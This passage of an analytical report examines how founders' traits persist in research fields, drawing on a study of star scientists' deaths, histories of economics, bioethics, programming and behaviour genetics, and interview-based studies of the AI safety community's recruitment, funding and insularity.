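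Excluding the star's own papers, output by former collaborators fell by 20.7% relative to the comparison subfields, while output by non-collaborators rose by 8.6%. Collaborators had written only about 11% of the papers, so total output probably rose by around 5%, though that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. Both effects grew over the following years, and neither was visible before the death. Government grants followed the same pattern.

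The star's collaborators presumably knew the star's methods and problems as well as anyone, yet they contributed much less to the subfield after the star died. Part of what had looked like a settled direction evidently needed a living person to maintain it. A postdoc who keeps patenting after leaving an adviser has retained the habit, but a subfield that changes course within a few years of a star's death has a weaker imprint than its earlier stability suggested.

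### New ideas or only new names

Most of the additional work came from scientists who had done little or nothing in the subfield before, though they were not necessarily new to science. Azoulay and colleagues grouped non-collaborators' papers by how often other scientists eventually cited them, and found that these newcomers' papers were cited unusually often.

| Citation rank among papers from the same year | Change in non-collaborators' papers after a star's death |
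|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The estimates for the lower three quarters are too imprecise to distinguish from zero, so nearly all the growth was in papers that many people later used.

Citations alone don't prove that the ideas were new, since a scientist who arrives from a large field may bring a large readership. Azoulay and colleagues therefore checked what the newcomers cited and wrote about. The newcomers' papers dealt with the subfield's central problems, but the growth came from papers that cited none of its earlier work, whose number rose by about 14%. The growth was also in papers that drew on recent rather than older research. However, the newcomers' work didn't overturn what came before, as measured by whether later scientists stopped citing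 a paper's predecessors. The newcomers mostly brought new methods and sources to existing questions.

Azoulay and colleagues could identify only authors who were on the faculty of American medical schools or had grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They could therefore have miscounted a star's former student who had moved to a company or abroad as a non-collaborator. The same error affects the comparison subfields, so it would distort the result only if such people changed their behaviour after the star died, for instance by returning to problems they had left to their old supervisor.

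The newcomers also didn't publish more overall. They wrote fewer papers in their previous subfields, so each death redirected their effort. Nobody measured what those subfields lost, so it's unclear whether science gained.

### Who keeps outsiders away

Stars rarely had formal power over who entered their subfields. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the NIH panels that evaluate grant applications, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think the prospect of challenging a famous scientist was enough to discourage people from entering. Non-collaborators' output rose by about 13% after the death of a star with more citations than the median, but by 4% after the death of a less-cited one.

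Newcomers entered some of the more eminent stars' subfields much more readily than others. Azoulay and colleagues split the subfields at the median on several features.

| Feature of the subfield | Growth where the feature was below the median | Growth where it was above the median |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of its papers' subject matter | 22% | 7% |
| Share of references that point back into the subfield | 17% | 10% |
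| Tendency of co-authors to form closed circles | 14% | 7% |
| Editorials written by the star's collaborators, a sign of influence at journals | 16% | 9% |
| Number of the star's collaborators on NIH panels | 14% | −8% |
| Collaborators' share of the subfield's NIH funding | 19% | 9% |

All the rows show differences in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than that agreement suggests, because the three differences in coherence are not statistically significant and a tight-knit subfield probably scores high on several rows at once. Something else about close-knit subfields may have put newcomers off, since only the timing of the deaths was random. For this reason, Azoulay and colleagues describe these results as correlations.

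After a star scientist's death, non-collaborators' output still rose by 9% where the star's former collaborators wrote many editorials. It fell only where many collaborators sat on funding panels, and that estimate is compatible with anything from a 23% fall to an 11% rise. *The Social Abduction of Science* (2021) describes these results less carefully, saying that outsiders did not arrive when former collaborators kept editorial influence or control of funding.

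Azoulay and colleagues became more cautious between their working paper and the final article. In the working paper's abstract, they concluded that stars tend to hold on to their position "a bit too long", a judgement missing from the published abstract. In the final article, they allow that gatekeeping may help a new field, because shared assumptions and methods let researchers build on one another's work. AI safety was arguably such a field around 2005, when most computer scientists would have dismissed its central question.

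### Fields whose founders are still active

Most of AI safety's founders are alive, so the field hasn't yet experienced the loss of leaders that Azoulay and colleagues studied. If their biomedical result carries over, some of AI safety's founding traits look more durable now than they will once the founders retire. The 2024 closure of the Future of Humanity Institute isn't an equivalent test, because its researchers could keep working on the same problems elsewhere.

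Founders in AI safety have also had more direct control than the biomedical stars. Bostrom ran an institute, and Karnofsky led the field's largest funder. Only six of the 452 stars sat on funding panels or edited journals, so the biomedical study can't show how much direct control matters. Its results for collaborators suggest that the people whom founders trained, hired or funded could keep protecting a research agenda after the founders left.

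Azoulay and colleagues studied the life sciences, where most scientists work in small clusters around a laboratory head, and they warned against extending their findings to fields organised in other ways. They expect insiders to succeed a leader in fields that need very expensive equipment, because insiders control access to it. Newcomers may find it easier to enter fields where people work alone. AI safety contains both kinds of work, since a mathematician can study future systems alone, while experiments on the largest models depend on the companies that own them. The biomedical subfields were also tiny, averaging about 76 papers each when the star died, so one research agenda at MIRI would be a closer match than AI safety as a whole.

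Azoulay and colleagues have made their data public, but later researchers have tended to build on the result without repeating the test in another discipline. *Limited Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge Forecasts Collapse* (2023), for example, reuses the same subfields to study the rise and fall of citations and includes a star's death among its controls. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) uses the original finding to warn that as researchers in a field adopt the same assumptions, methods and data, they confirm one another's results more easily, which can make the field look more certain than it should be. Agreement among AI safety researchers who learned from the same few people would need to be discounted for the same reason.

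Founders who keep hiring may be changed by the people they hire. *The Impact of Heterogeneous Shared Leadership in Scientific Teams* (2023) summarises research by Cui and colleagues, who found that as scientists age, they cite older work and challenge new ideas more often, but that younger co-authors slow these changes.

A field can also open up to lower-status scientists while its leaders are still working. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed more than 5,000 scientists who had published at leading machine-learning venues in the decade before AlexNet. That neural network's success at recognising images in 2012 started the shift from older statistical methods to deep learning. Scientists who had been successful, or who belonged to established teams, adapted more slowly. Those who stayed close to their earlier work published more papers, but from 2013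 their papers had less impact. Bao and colleagues argue that the leaders' expertise had lost its value, which created an opening for lower-status scientists much like the one a star's death creates.

Bao and colleagues limit their conclusion to fast-moving fields organised around conferences, a description that fits much of technical AI safety. Newcomers who can run experiments on current AI systems have less reason to defer to the founders on research methods, but this skill gives them no particular advantage in arguments about what people owe future generations.

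## Histories of four fields: economics, bioethics, programming and behaviour genetics

Azoulay and colleagues needed only a few years of data to see small biomedical subfields change. A whole field changes more slowly, and its founders may give it moral or political aims as well as research problems. Economics, bioethics, computer programming and behaviour genetics are old enough that historians have followed their founding traits over decades. Each history below covers who founded the field, what trait they gave it, what pressure came with growth, how much of the trait remained, and what kept or removed it.

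### The reform programme of American economics

In September 1885 a group of scholars, ministers and social reformers met at Saratoga Springs, New York, and founded the American Economic Association (AEA). Economics was not yet a separate academic discipline in the United States. Richard Ely, a 31-year-old professor at Johns Hopkins University, organised the meeting. Bateman and Kapstein (1999), in *Retrospectives*, call him the most popular figure in the Social Gospel movement, whose members wanted to build a just society on Christian ethics. The AEA's founders considered their work a science whose purpose was to improve the lives of the poor and the working class.

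Ely wanted the association to have a written platform. Kling reproduces part of a draft in *The Early American Economic Association*, and an economist who believed in free markets would have found it hard to sign. It describes the state as "an educational and ethical agency" whose help is indispensable to human progress, and laissez-faire, the doctrine that government should leave the economy alone, as "unsafe in politics and unsound in morals".

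But economists needed university posts. According to an essay in Democracy Journal, rich donors endowed some of the universities, and state legislatures that listened to rich men paid for the rest. From the mid-1880s, powerful opponents went after economists whose views they disliked, and these quarrels became disputes about academic freedom. In one such dispute, in 1894, critics accused Ely of promoting socialism. According to EBSCO's *Richard Theodore Ely*, his university investigated, cleared him and affirmed the principle of academic freedom.

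That protection probably limited economists' advocacy. A university can defend a professor's expert judgement more easily than his campaign for a cause, which gave economists a reason to keep the two apart. The historian Mary Furner describes a lasting tension in the early social sciences between needing to be recognised as objective and wanting to advocate reform. She finds that in the 1890s economists came to define their subject more narrowly, around markets. The essay in Democracy Journal describes the outcome as a bargain in which Ely and his allies won acceptance for the historical and institutional study of economic life but gave up the impulse to reform that had led them to found the AEA.

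Part of Ely's method survived, but his creed did not. He was still alive and working when this happened. He served as the association's president in 1900 and 1901, and his textbook was widely used. Planck's remark about opponents dying off does not fit this case, because the founders themselves went along with the change.

The American Economic Association went on honouring Ely long after it had dropped his programme, and in 1962 it named an annual lecture after him. In April 2020, its *Committee Recommendation regarding Renaming the Ely Lecture Series* (2020) reported that he had also written approvingly of eugenics and slavery, attacked immigrants and favoured segregation. A field's tributes to a founder are poor evidence of what it inherited from him, and its members may have forgotten the less attractive half of the founding culture.

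Outside pressure may not be the whole explanation, because the timing also fits two others. Economists were getting better tools for analysing prices in the late nineteenth century, so some may have turned to markets because they could make progress there. Ministers and reformers also presumably made up a shrinking share of the discipline as it acquired doctoral programmes.

### How bioethics moved from theology to principles

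Bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology, also lost a religious programme, and in this case the sociologist John Evans has described the steps in more detail. In *The Social Context of Religion in the Jurisdictions of Bioethics*, he dates the American field to the late 1950s or early 1960s, when scientists thought they were close to human cloning, test-tube babies, artificial organs and even mind control. The public regarded the ethics of such things as a matter for theologians, who joined the debate.

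One of them was Paul Ramsey of Princeton, who lectured at Yale in April 1969 on the definition of death, care for the dying, organ transplants and research on human subjects. An essay published by CBC Network (2005) calls the lectures and the resulting book the field's "founding preaching and scriptures". The word "bioethics" first appeared in print a year after the lectures.

Evans's argument depends on distinguishing ends from means. People who argue about the ends of gene editing, as theologians typically do, ask whether it should serve health, economic efficiency or perhaps the perfection of the species. People who argue about means take the end as given and ask whether a particular experiment serves it.

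At first they did so in openly religious language. In the early 1970s they dropped it so that secular colleagues would understand and welcome them, but they kept asking the same kind of question, such as what a human being is or what medicine is for. Then the audience changed. A review in Commonweal repeats Evans's count of eleven federal bioethics commissions since 1974, and universities and hospitals set up their own committees. A committee that has to approve or reject an experiment this month can't begin by debating what a human being is. Its members want rules they can apply the same way to every case and present as the values of the whole public.

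A short list of principles met that need. The Belmont Report, which a federal commission published in 1979, has three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. A textbook from the same year has four, and the general approach became known as principlism. American law now requires review boards to apply such principles, and a university that ignored them could lose its federal research money. A new profession of bioethicists, distinct from theologians and philosophers, developed to apply the principles. The theologian James Gustafson had already complained in 1978 that ethicists were being asked when to switch off a particular patient's respirator in much the same spirit as one might ask whether carpenters' helpers in Kansas City should earn $8.20 or $8.55 an hour.

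Evans rejects the explanation that theologians lost ground because a secular country had no use for talk about God. The order of events supports him, because the theologians had given up religious language before the commissions arrived. His stronger evidence is where theologians work now. They are mostly absent from research review and hospital consultation, and some take part in debates about public policy, but they are still active in what he calls cultural bioethics, where people try to persuade the public about values without drafting rules. A general distaste for religion should have reduced their presence in all these areas. However, theologians may simply prefer public argument to committee work, and the division of bioethics into these areas is Evans's own.

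Bioethicists also disagree about whether the decline of religion was good for their field. CBHD's *Saving God* (2015), which summarises a talk about Evans's books, reports that some celebrate it as a triumph of reason, while other prominent bioethicists regret it. On the first view, religion declined because its arguments were weaker. Evans replies in *What is Bioethics* that which arguments count as good depends on the social setting. This seems right about committees, but it doesn't settle whether the theologians' arguments were any good.

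Religious concerns sometimes remained in government documents in altered form, and Evans distinguishes two kinds of alteration. In a "condensed translation", the writer simplifies a value and drops its religious wording but keeps the core. In a "transmutation", the writer takes a marginal part of the value that happens to match an accepted principle and treats the value and the principle as the same. In the early 1980s, for example, a government commission decided that the worry about "playing God" was really a worry about safety. Someone who searched the commission's report for the theologians' concern would be misled by finding it mentioned, because its meaning had changed.

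The principles have lasted for almost half a century, far longer than the religious language did. The 1970s look like a later sensitive period that left a deeper mark than the founding. Yet Evans says nobody has ever determined whether the public holds these principles. Depending on one customer, the government, also turned out to be risky. In *The History and Future of Bioethics*, Evans argues that the government's views changed after the 1980s and that policy-makers became less inclined to take professional bioethicists' advice.

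### The tests that selected programmers

Programming began with its employers' ideas about whom to hire, not with a creed like Ely's. In the 1940s the University of Pennsylvania chose six women to set up calculations on ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Stanford University's *Researcher reveals how "Computer Geeks" replaced "Computer Girls"* reports a lecture by the historian Nathan Ensmenger, who said that managers expected this work to be clerical, like filing, and reserved the hardware for male engineers. Programming proved hard, and employers began to train men for it as well.

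Employers soon needed far more programmers than they could find, and they didn't know what made a good one. A 2013 review of Ensmenger's book in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine describes IBM advertisements from 1956 that sought people with an interest in music or chess, or with "a lively imagination". The first advertisements drew two applicants who were new to programming, one of whom proved suitable.

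Employers hoped that aptitude tests would be a better way to choose programmers. The main one was IBM's Programmer Aptitude Test, which 700,000 people took in 1967 alone, according to Thoughtworks, a software consultancy. Such tests emphasised mathematics, although there was little evidence that much data processing required it. Ensmenger adds that the answers circulated in college fraternities and Elks lodges, which admitted only men.

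The industry did try to check its tests. Reinstedt, Hammidi and colleagues (1964), in *Computer Personnel Research Group Programmer Performance Prediction Study*, gave IBM's test, an interest questionnaire and two other forms to 534 programmers at 24 organisations and compared the results with ratings of their work. The design was sensible but had a major limitation. Everyone in the study already worked as a programmer, so it couldn't show how well people rejected for low scores would have done.

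The personality profile came next, in 1964 and 1965, when William Cannon and Dallis Perry, two psychologists engaged by the System Development Corporation, studied what programmers liked and disliked. dblp's *4th SIGCPR 1966* (1966) lists their paper, "A vocational interest scale for computer programmers", alongside a survey of how employers used tests. They worked from the Strong Vocational Interest Blank, a long questionnaire about activities and occupations. A scale of this kind gives points for answers that people in an occupation give more often than other people do. A high score means that the applicant resembles existing programmers, but it does not measure the ability to program. Selecting applicants by score therefore builds in homophily, a preference for similar people.

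According to Blopig (2022), a research group's blog, the sample was 1,400 people, 1,200 of them men. The psychologists found that programmers' interests were mostly like those of other white-collar professionals. The striking difference was their "disinterest in people" and their dislike of "activities involving close personal interaction".

A preference for this type could change who gets in, even if the employer never considers an applicant's sex. Suppose 60 men and 40 women apply, all equally able, and half of the men but only 30% of the women say they would rather work alone. A firm that hires everyone who gives this answer takes 30 men and 12 women, so women's share drops from 40% to 29%. If the next year's applicants have the same mix as the people just hired, women will make up 19% of the second intake.

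Ensmenger thinks something like this happened. Employers looked for people who fitted the existing type, and young people chose careers where they expected to fit in, so the stereotype persisted after the original tests had lost their importance. In his short account, *The Cult of Masculinity in Computing* (2014), he says only that the tests' widespread use "helped create and reinforce" the image of the programmer as young, male and antisocial. He also gives weight to later developments, including the "computer bums" of university laboratories in the late 1970s and the press coverage of hackers that followed.

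Thomas Misa, another historian of computing, disputes the larger story in which men took over a women's occupation during the 1960s and 1970s. For Misa (2021), in *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Computing*, the Charles Babbage Institute's lists of people at computer users' meetings supplied much of the evidence. He combined them with early membership rolls of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) and inferred the sex of more than 50,000 people, mostly from first names. Together with official statistics, they give this picture:

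| Period | Women's share |
|---|---|
| 1948 | 7.6% of named ACM members |
| 1950s | Up to about 10% of the computing community |
| 1960s and 1970s | Rising to roughly 12–20% in the user groups |
| 1970 | 22.5% of the computing workforce, from the census |
| Mid-1980s | 38% of the computing workforce, the peak |
| 2011 | 27% of the computing workforce |

Women's share was therefore growing while employers relied on the tests. Misa dates the departure of women to after the mid-1980s and looks for its causes in that period, when personal computers and video games spread and films and magazines made heroes of male "nerds". If 200 of the 1,400 people Cannon and Perry surveyed were women, that is 14%, about what one would expect from Misa's figures for user groups of the time. Their sample therefore seems to have been about as male as the occupation itself.

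Misa acknowledges that hardly any of the user groups in his data was a representative sample. Companies probably sent senior people to conferences, so the lists may miss women in junior jobs, and the 1970 census figure is indeed higher than the user groups'. But this undercount could produce the rise by itself only if it shrank a great deal over time. In *Women's Participation in Computing* (2024), Misa points out that the federal statistics also rise until the mid-1980s. He doesn't deny that exclusion occurred. In *Dynamics of Gender Bias in Software Engineering* (2025), he examined who wrote the papers at software engineering's leading conference from 1976 to 2010 and found a dozen years in which the exclusion of women was statistically significant.

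The rising share of women doesn't show that the tests were harmless, because it might have risen faster without them. But not every test worked against women, since a woman without a degree could use an aptitude test to show a skill that employers otherwise inferred from a diploma. Comparing firms that used the personality profiles with similar firms that did not would help measure the profiles' effect. Without such a comparison, the case for a lasting stereotype of the detached programmer is reasonably good, but the case that 1960s hiring tests caused the shortage of women decades later is weak.

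### Behaviour genetics and the habit of defence

The sociologist Aaron Panofsky wrote a history of behaviour genetics, *Misbehaving Science*, and Distillations' *Losing the Genetic Lottery* (2023) draws on an interview with him. The field's founders in the 1950s wanted to rescue genetics from its association with the Nazis. They worked on fruit flies, dogs, monkeys and twins, and generally agreed that research on racial differences was scientifically hopeless and socially destructive. Many of them distrusted heritability, the share of a trait's variation within a population that is associated with genetic differences. Jerry Hirsch, who bred fruit flies, wanted to know how genes affected behaviour and thought that asking how much they mattered was at best a first step.

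Even Plomin (2023), a historian with very different sympathies, reports the early emphasis on animals. In *Celebrating a Century of Research in Behavioral Genetics*, he recalls that the textbook that defined the field in 1960 dealt mostly with nonhuman animals, and that its authors "considered omitting human studies completely". Other researchers cited a 1963 *Science* review of 52 studies of the heredity of IQ only 22 times in five years.

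In 1969 the psychologist Arthur Jensen published an article that was cited 900 times in its first five years. He argued that IQ was about 80% heritable, that preschool programmes for poor children would therefore fail, and that environment could not account for the whole gap in average scores between black and white Americans. The well-known flaw in this reasoning is that heritability within a group does not explain differences between groups, which may live in different conditions. Students burned Jensen in effigy, and he received death threats.

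Some behaviour geneticists left the field. Others, including Hirsch, wanted nothing to do with Jensen. A third group looked for a compromise, which Panofsky calls an "arm's length embrace". As the dispute went on, more people left and the dissenters who stayed lost influence. By the mid-1970s heritability, once a marginal concern, was becoming a central one. Panofsky says in UCLA Luskin's *Aaron Panofsky Explores Controversies in "Misbehaving Science"* that a cooperative field had turned into "an archipelago of mutually distrusting groups".

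Some scientists who disliked Jensen's claims still defended him. The *Review of Misbehaving Science* in *Medical Anthropology Quarterly* sets out Panofsky's explanation. Critics tended to denounce behaviour genetics as a whole, so its members defended colleagues under attack for fear that everyone's research would be discredited. This harmed the science. New Scientist (2014) quotes Panofsky's remark that it became hard "to distinguish constructive criticism from destructive attacks", which made researchers less willing to criticise one another.

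The field's next test came in 1994, when Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray published *The Bell Curve*, which again connected race, IQ and genes. As Panofsky (2019) recounts in *Can Behavior Genetics Free Itself from Racial Supremacy*, 52 intelligence researchers, about two dozen of them leading behaviour geneticists, signed a statement in the *Wall Street Journal* that endorsed the book's picture of IQ and said that genetics "could be involved" in the racial gap. In 1995 Glayde Whitney, the president of the Behavior Genetics Association, used his address at its annual meeting to call for research into the genetic roots of racial differences in behaviour, and linked crime rates to the proportion of black people in a population. Several members walked out. After a bitter argument, the association took no official action against him. Its incoming president, Pierre Roubertoux, and another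 board member, Wim Crusio, resigned from the board, and some people, including Roubertoux, left for a newer society.

Panofsky sets aside two simpler explanations and attributes the signatures to a habit of protecting colleagues from outsiders. One is that the signatories thought their science supported claims about race, but one of them told him that the available tools could not answer the question and that trying would be "completely uninformative". He also doesn't think politics explains it, because behaviour geneticists held a range of political opinions and mostly tried to stay out of such fights.

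The departures probably helped keep that habit alive. In 1969 and again in 1995, many of the people most likely to change it resigned or moved elsewhere, much as the misfits do in Harrison and Carroll's simulation. The field also had nobody with the authority to settle the matter. In Public Seminar's *What to Do About Racial Supremacy in Behavior Genetics* (2019), Panofsky recalls readers asking him whether behaviour genetics was too loosely organised to count as a proper field. He eventually decided that this looseness left the field too weak to resolve its controversies or drop them.

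Plomin, a leading behaviour geneticist, gives a different history. He starts with the twin and adoption studies of the 1920s, so in his account the field's original tradition was measuring genetic influence. Nazi eugenics and psychologists' enthusiasm for explaining behaviour through learning then interrupted it. He says research grew quickly in the 1970s, despite the hostility, because larger and better studies kept producing discoveries. The two histories agree on many facts but differ on when the field was founded, which determines whether the later interest in heritability was a departure from the founding culture or a return to it.

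The date also matters for the defensive habit. The Behavior Genetics Association and its journal both began in 1970, the year after Jensen's article. The controversy came late in the research field's history but was already under way when the association was founded.

The American debate about genetics, race and intelligence evidently returns for reasons outside behaviour genetics, which is a further reason for caution. *The Cyclical Return of the IQ Controversy* identifies four periods when the debate was especially important, and the first two, in 1916 and the early 1950s, came before Jensen. Only the field's way of responding to the debate can count as the field's own trait, and some of Whitney's defenders may have acted from a sincere belief in intellectual freedom. Panofsky's interviews make the habit plausible, and the mismatch between what a signatory believed and what they signed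 is hard to explain otherwise, but the interviews can't show how common that mismatch was.

### Creeds and selection rules

| Field | Founding trait | Pressure as the field grew | Decades later | Likely mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Religious and political reform | Economists needed secure university posts | Creed gone, some of the method kept | Founders traded advocacy for academic standing |
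| Bioethics | Theological debate about ends | Commissions and review boards needed usable rules | Religious argument rare near official decisions | Government became the main customer |
| Programming | Hiring by tests and personality profiles | Employers needed far more staff | Stereotype of the detached man still strong | Selection by resemblance, though its effect on women's numbers is disputed |
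| Behaviour genetics | Rejection of eugenics and race research | Public attacks after 1969 | Original consensus gone, defensive habit kept | Dissenters left and the rest closed ranks |

Ely's colleagues and the theologians both stood to gain by giving up an explicit creed. A donor or a senator who disagrees with a written programme can object to it by name, and people outside a field have no reason to fund or obey a body that requires beliefs they don't share. In both cases the change began within about fifteen years of the founding. Behaviour genetics lost its founding consensus for almost the opposite reason. Its members were under attack from outside and became less willing to disown one another. A founding creed can therefore fade for reasons other than a field's need for authority.

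The four histories don't clearly show that selection rules lasted where creeds did not. Programming should be the best example, but it is the case where historians disagree most about what selection did. In behaviour genetics, the selection that mattered was in who left, and no one designed it. In economics and bioethics, creed and selection are hard to separate because new patrons changed the creed and the entry requirements together. Once a doctorate or training in applied ethics became the normal way in, fewer newcomers had been ministers or theologians. In the simple model, r fell, which would have lowered the long-run share of people with the founding trait even if no founder had changed his mind.

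The principles of bioethics are explicit and have hardly changed since 1979. Review boards must apply them, and researchers who want federal money must satisfy the boards. This fits Zucker's view that written rules help a routine last. Whether a trait is a belief or a hiring practice may matter less than whether every newcomer has to deal with it to enter the field, be paid or get permission.

For AI safety, this makes the founders' ethics more vulnerable than their work habits, since funders can ask applicants for a probability but hardly for a sense of duty to future generations. The history of bioethics also suggests that a change of vocabulary, such as dropping the effective altruist name, may not mean that the underlying questions have changed. The theologians changed their language first and kept asking their old questions for several years, until the committees no longer needed the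 answers.

These four cases can't establish how often creeds fade. They were chosen for contrast, and only two involve a creed that met a demand for outside authority. Even if such creeds faded in only half of all fields, two fields picked at random would both show the pattern a quarter of the time, and these two were not picked at random. Historians are also more likely to write about fields that became important. A group that kept its creed, never won a university post or a government contract, and broke up after ten years would count against the pattern, but no one may have written its history.

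## Interviews and first-hand accounts of AI safety

Historians of economics and bioethics could draw on decades of minutes, textbooks and completed careers. AI safety is only about 25 years old, so much of what we know about its culture comes from its members, or from researchers and journalists who have talked to them. Members can explain why they do things, which we can't learn by counting papers. But they have jobs, friends and reputations in the field, and these may bias their accounts.

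An early attempt to identify the founders' legacy was an EA Forum post published after Open Philanthropy and other large funders had begun funding AI safety. The post examined the histories of the Singularity Institute, FHI and GiveWell to learn what kind of grant turns out to matter.

The Singularity Institute's technical work did poorly by this test. Some of Yudkowsky's early writing seems to have persuaded important people to take the danger seriously, but later researchers mostly didn't build on its concepts. The main exception was decision theory, the study of how an ideal agent should choose, where current work built directly on work from those years. LessWrong had a much larger effect. In the author's view, it led a substantial number of people to devote their careers to AI safety, and its local meetups spread a distinctive culture. The author also knew two people who came to work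 on AI safety full time through the institute's fellowships, and guessed there were at least two more.

FHI's early research mattered mostly because it gave Bostrom the academic standing that helped *Superintelligence* reach readers. People from GiveWell, which never focused on AI safety, created Open Philanthropy and brought to it the habit of treating charity as a serious intellectual subject.

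The author attributed all this to feedback loops. New staff adopt the culture they find (socialisation). Some later start their own organisations and can carry that culture into them (secondhand imprinting). Funders then decide whether to support similar organisations based partly on how well the earlier ones seem to have done.

The founder-imprinting account is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The author called the history very rough and admitted in a footnote to having only intuitions about LessWrong's cultural influence. The author also started from three organisations that everyone already considered important, and so had little chance of noticing founding traits that had vanished. The claim about technical papers is the easiest to check because citations can be traced, unlike a shared way of arguing.

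A message from the time better supports the claim about people. In April 2003, almost six years before LessWrong opened, Yudkowsky told the SL4 mailing list that a lack of people was blocking his work and that he might write a book on rationality to attract them. He thought the people his institute needed were almost certainly rationalists already, and he doubted that he could find them with a job advertisement. His later blog posts did much of what he had wanted the book to do. So at least one founder set out to recruit people for their habits of thought. In the simple model of a growing field, he was trying to raise r, the share of recruits who already have a founding trait when they arrive.

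### Why people joined

Interviews can show what attracted those recruits. *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025) draws on 46 interviews with people in effective altruism, existential risk research and transhumanism, plus 15 later interviews on AI safety. The original 46 took place between 2016 and 2021 in the San Francisco Bay Area, Oxford, Cambridge and London.

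A graduate student in computer science said that he had at first rejected effective altruists' arguments about AI because they seemed to conflict with what he knew about machine learning. He changed his mind after thinking about population ethics, the part of moral philosophy concerned with how much weight to give people who don't exist yet. A computer science professor chose not to spend more time on AI safety. He said that a better person might, but that he would lose his funding and could no longer support as many students.

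Both men treated the decision as a moral one, and at the time it meant sacrificing money and standing. That sacrifice has since become much smaller. In October 2025 MacAskill wrote that technical safety researchers could start at some employers on about $1 million a year, including shares. When the work required a sacrifice, choosing it was decent evidence of moral conviction. Well-paid jobs also attract people without that conviction, so AI safety may have lost a filter even if no employer changed its hiring criteria.

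Another interviewee pointed out that the people who promoted effective altruism's main causes had no professional background in them. Hedge fund staff started GiveWell, philosophers started Giving What We Can, and Yudkowsky had left high school. "So, everybody is self-taught", the interviewee said, and thought critics were right to raise the point. Taillandier and colleagues argue that effective altruists claimed authority because they were outsiders, on the grounds that outsiders would make morally better choices than academics. That attitude could easily persist after the shortage of experts that produced it has ended.

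The interviews also point to transhumanism as an older founding trait, one that surveys seldom cover. An FHI researcher described effective altruism's ambition to shape the long-term future as "the continuation of transhumanism in a much wider sense". If so, some transhumanist ideas have persisted without the name. However, Taillandier was tracing the history of transhumanism, so her sample was likely to include people who saw the connection.

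Not everyone inside the founding organisations shared their leaders' priorities either. A researcher at Open Philanthropy spoke of a "disconnect" between effective altruism's leaders, who had turned towards extinction risks, and the rest of the community. An FHI fellow hoped that the new concern for the far future was not "the fad of a weird longtermist cult". Longtermism is the view that effects on the distant future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Comparing today's doubters with a founding generation assumed to have had no doubts will therefore overstate any decline.

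### Four channels that reach newcomers

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues studied how the AI safety community recruits and holds together. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes their method as an ethnography, in which researchers observe people in their own settings. These were mostly online: forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. Ahmed and colleagues concluded that several overlapping circles, all interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, had merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

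One account opens with an imaginary student who joins a university group, reads *Superintelligence*, and follows debates on the forums. She takes a job at a technology company that builds language models and reads the community's research in her spare time. Eventually she notices that the same community has influenced most of her major decisions.

The abstract of a talk Ahmed gave at Princeton CITP, a university centre for technology policy, lists four channels that sustain the community. The right-hand column below is this report's inference from how each channel works.

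| Channel | How it could pass a founding trait to newcomers |
|---|---|
| Web forums and career advice | Readers pick up the vocabulary and style of argument, and advisers steer them towards particular jobs |
| AI forecasting | Participants practise putting probabilities on future events, including disasters |
| Research papers | New researchers take over the problems and definitions of earlier ones |
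| Prize competitions | Organisers choose the question and judge the answers, so outsiders have to argue on their terms |

A forum mostly attracts people who already like its way of arguing, so it works largely by selection. A prize can reach someone with no interest in the community, such as a student who enters for the money but still has to spend weeks thinking about the problem as the organisers see it.

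Ahmed and colleagues also found that the community relied heavily on trust, reputation and its own jargon, and warned that its members might come to think too much alike. Those members had spread across companies, universities and policy organisations, which gave a fairly small group a large say in public debate.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX tested how well the channels hold up. In 2022 its billionaire founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, committed large sums to the community through a grant-making body, the FTX Future Fund. Within a year FTX went bankrupt and the fund dissolved. Ahmed and colleagues reported that the community was "still going strong". That is some evidence that its culture didn't depend on one rich donor, although Open Philanthropy was still making grants.

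Their study defined the community by its interest in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk, so it was bound to find those ideas there. An engineer who tests medical software for dangerous errors might also call her work AI safety, but the study would leave her out. It can describe how the founding culture reaches newcomers who encounter it, but not what share of people in the field encounter it.

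The study appeared in a journal issue whose editors, according to Tech Policy Press, thought that a small group of industrialists limited what computer scientists could publish. Much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe matches what members say about themselves. Their critical purpose doesn't make their observations wrong, but it does make the authors less likely to dwell on cases where the community had changed its mind.

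*Studying People to Study AI* (2026) repeats the criticism that ties to effective altruism and rationalism made AI safety ideologically uniform and kept other voices out. It adds that the field has since expanded to include technical work on governance and the study of whole systems, including the people around a machine. Some of that growth came with new money. By one count, government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, and public bodies in several countries, including Britain, Canada and Australia, now pay for such work.

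### Friends, funders and fast posting

Philanthropy still matters a great deal to the non-profits, as *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes in detail. The article was published by Transformer, an online publication about AI, which discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. This connection makes the article more credible, because it criticises the world that Transformer's funder helped to build.

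Effective altruists provide only a small part of the money for global health, but they dominate the funding of AI safety organisations outside the companies. American federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. Coefficient Giving alone has put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. A small group of donors with similar ties also funds training programmes such as MATS, which pairs beginners with experienced researchers. Beginners may therefore first encounter the founders' network through a stipend, long before they read any of the founders' writing.

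Researchers also still cluster in London and the Bay Area. Transformer reports that a safety researcher in the Bay Area will almost certainly have close friends, colleagues or lovers in the same office or at one of the leading AI companies. Its sources thought that people generally handled the conflicts of interest in good faith. Academics marry one another too, and couples so often struggle to find posts at the same university that the difficulty is known as the two-body problem, but in AI safety some of the people in these relationships are supposed to check or fund the work of others.

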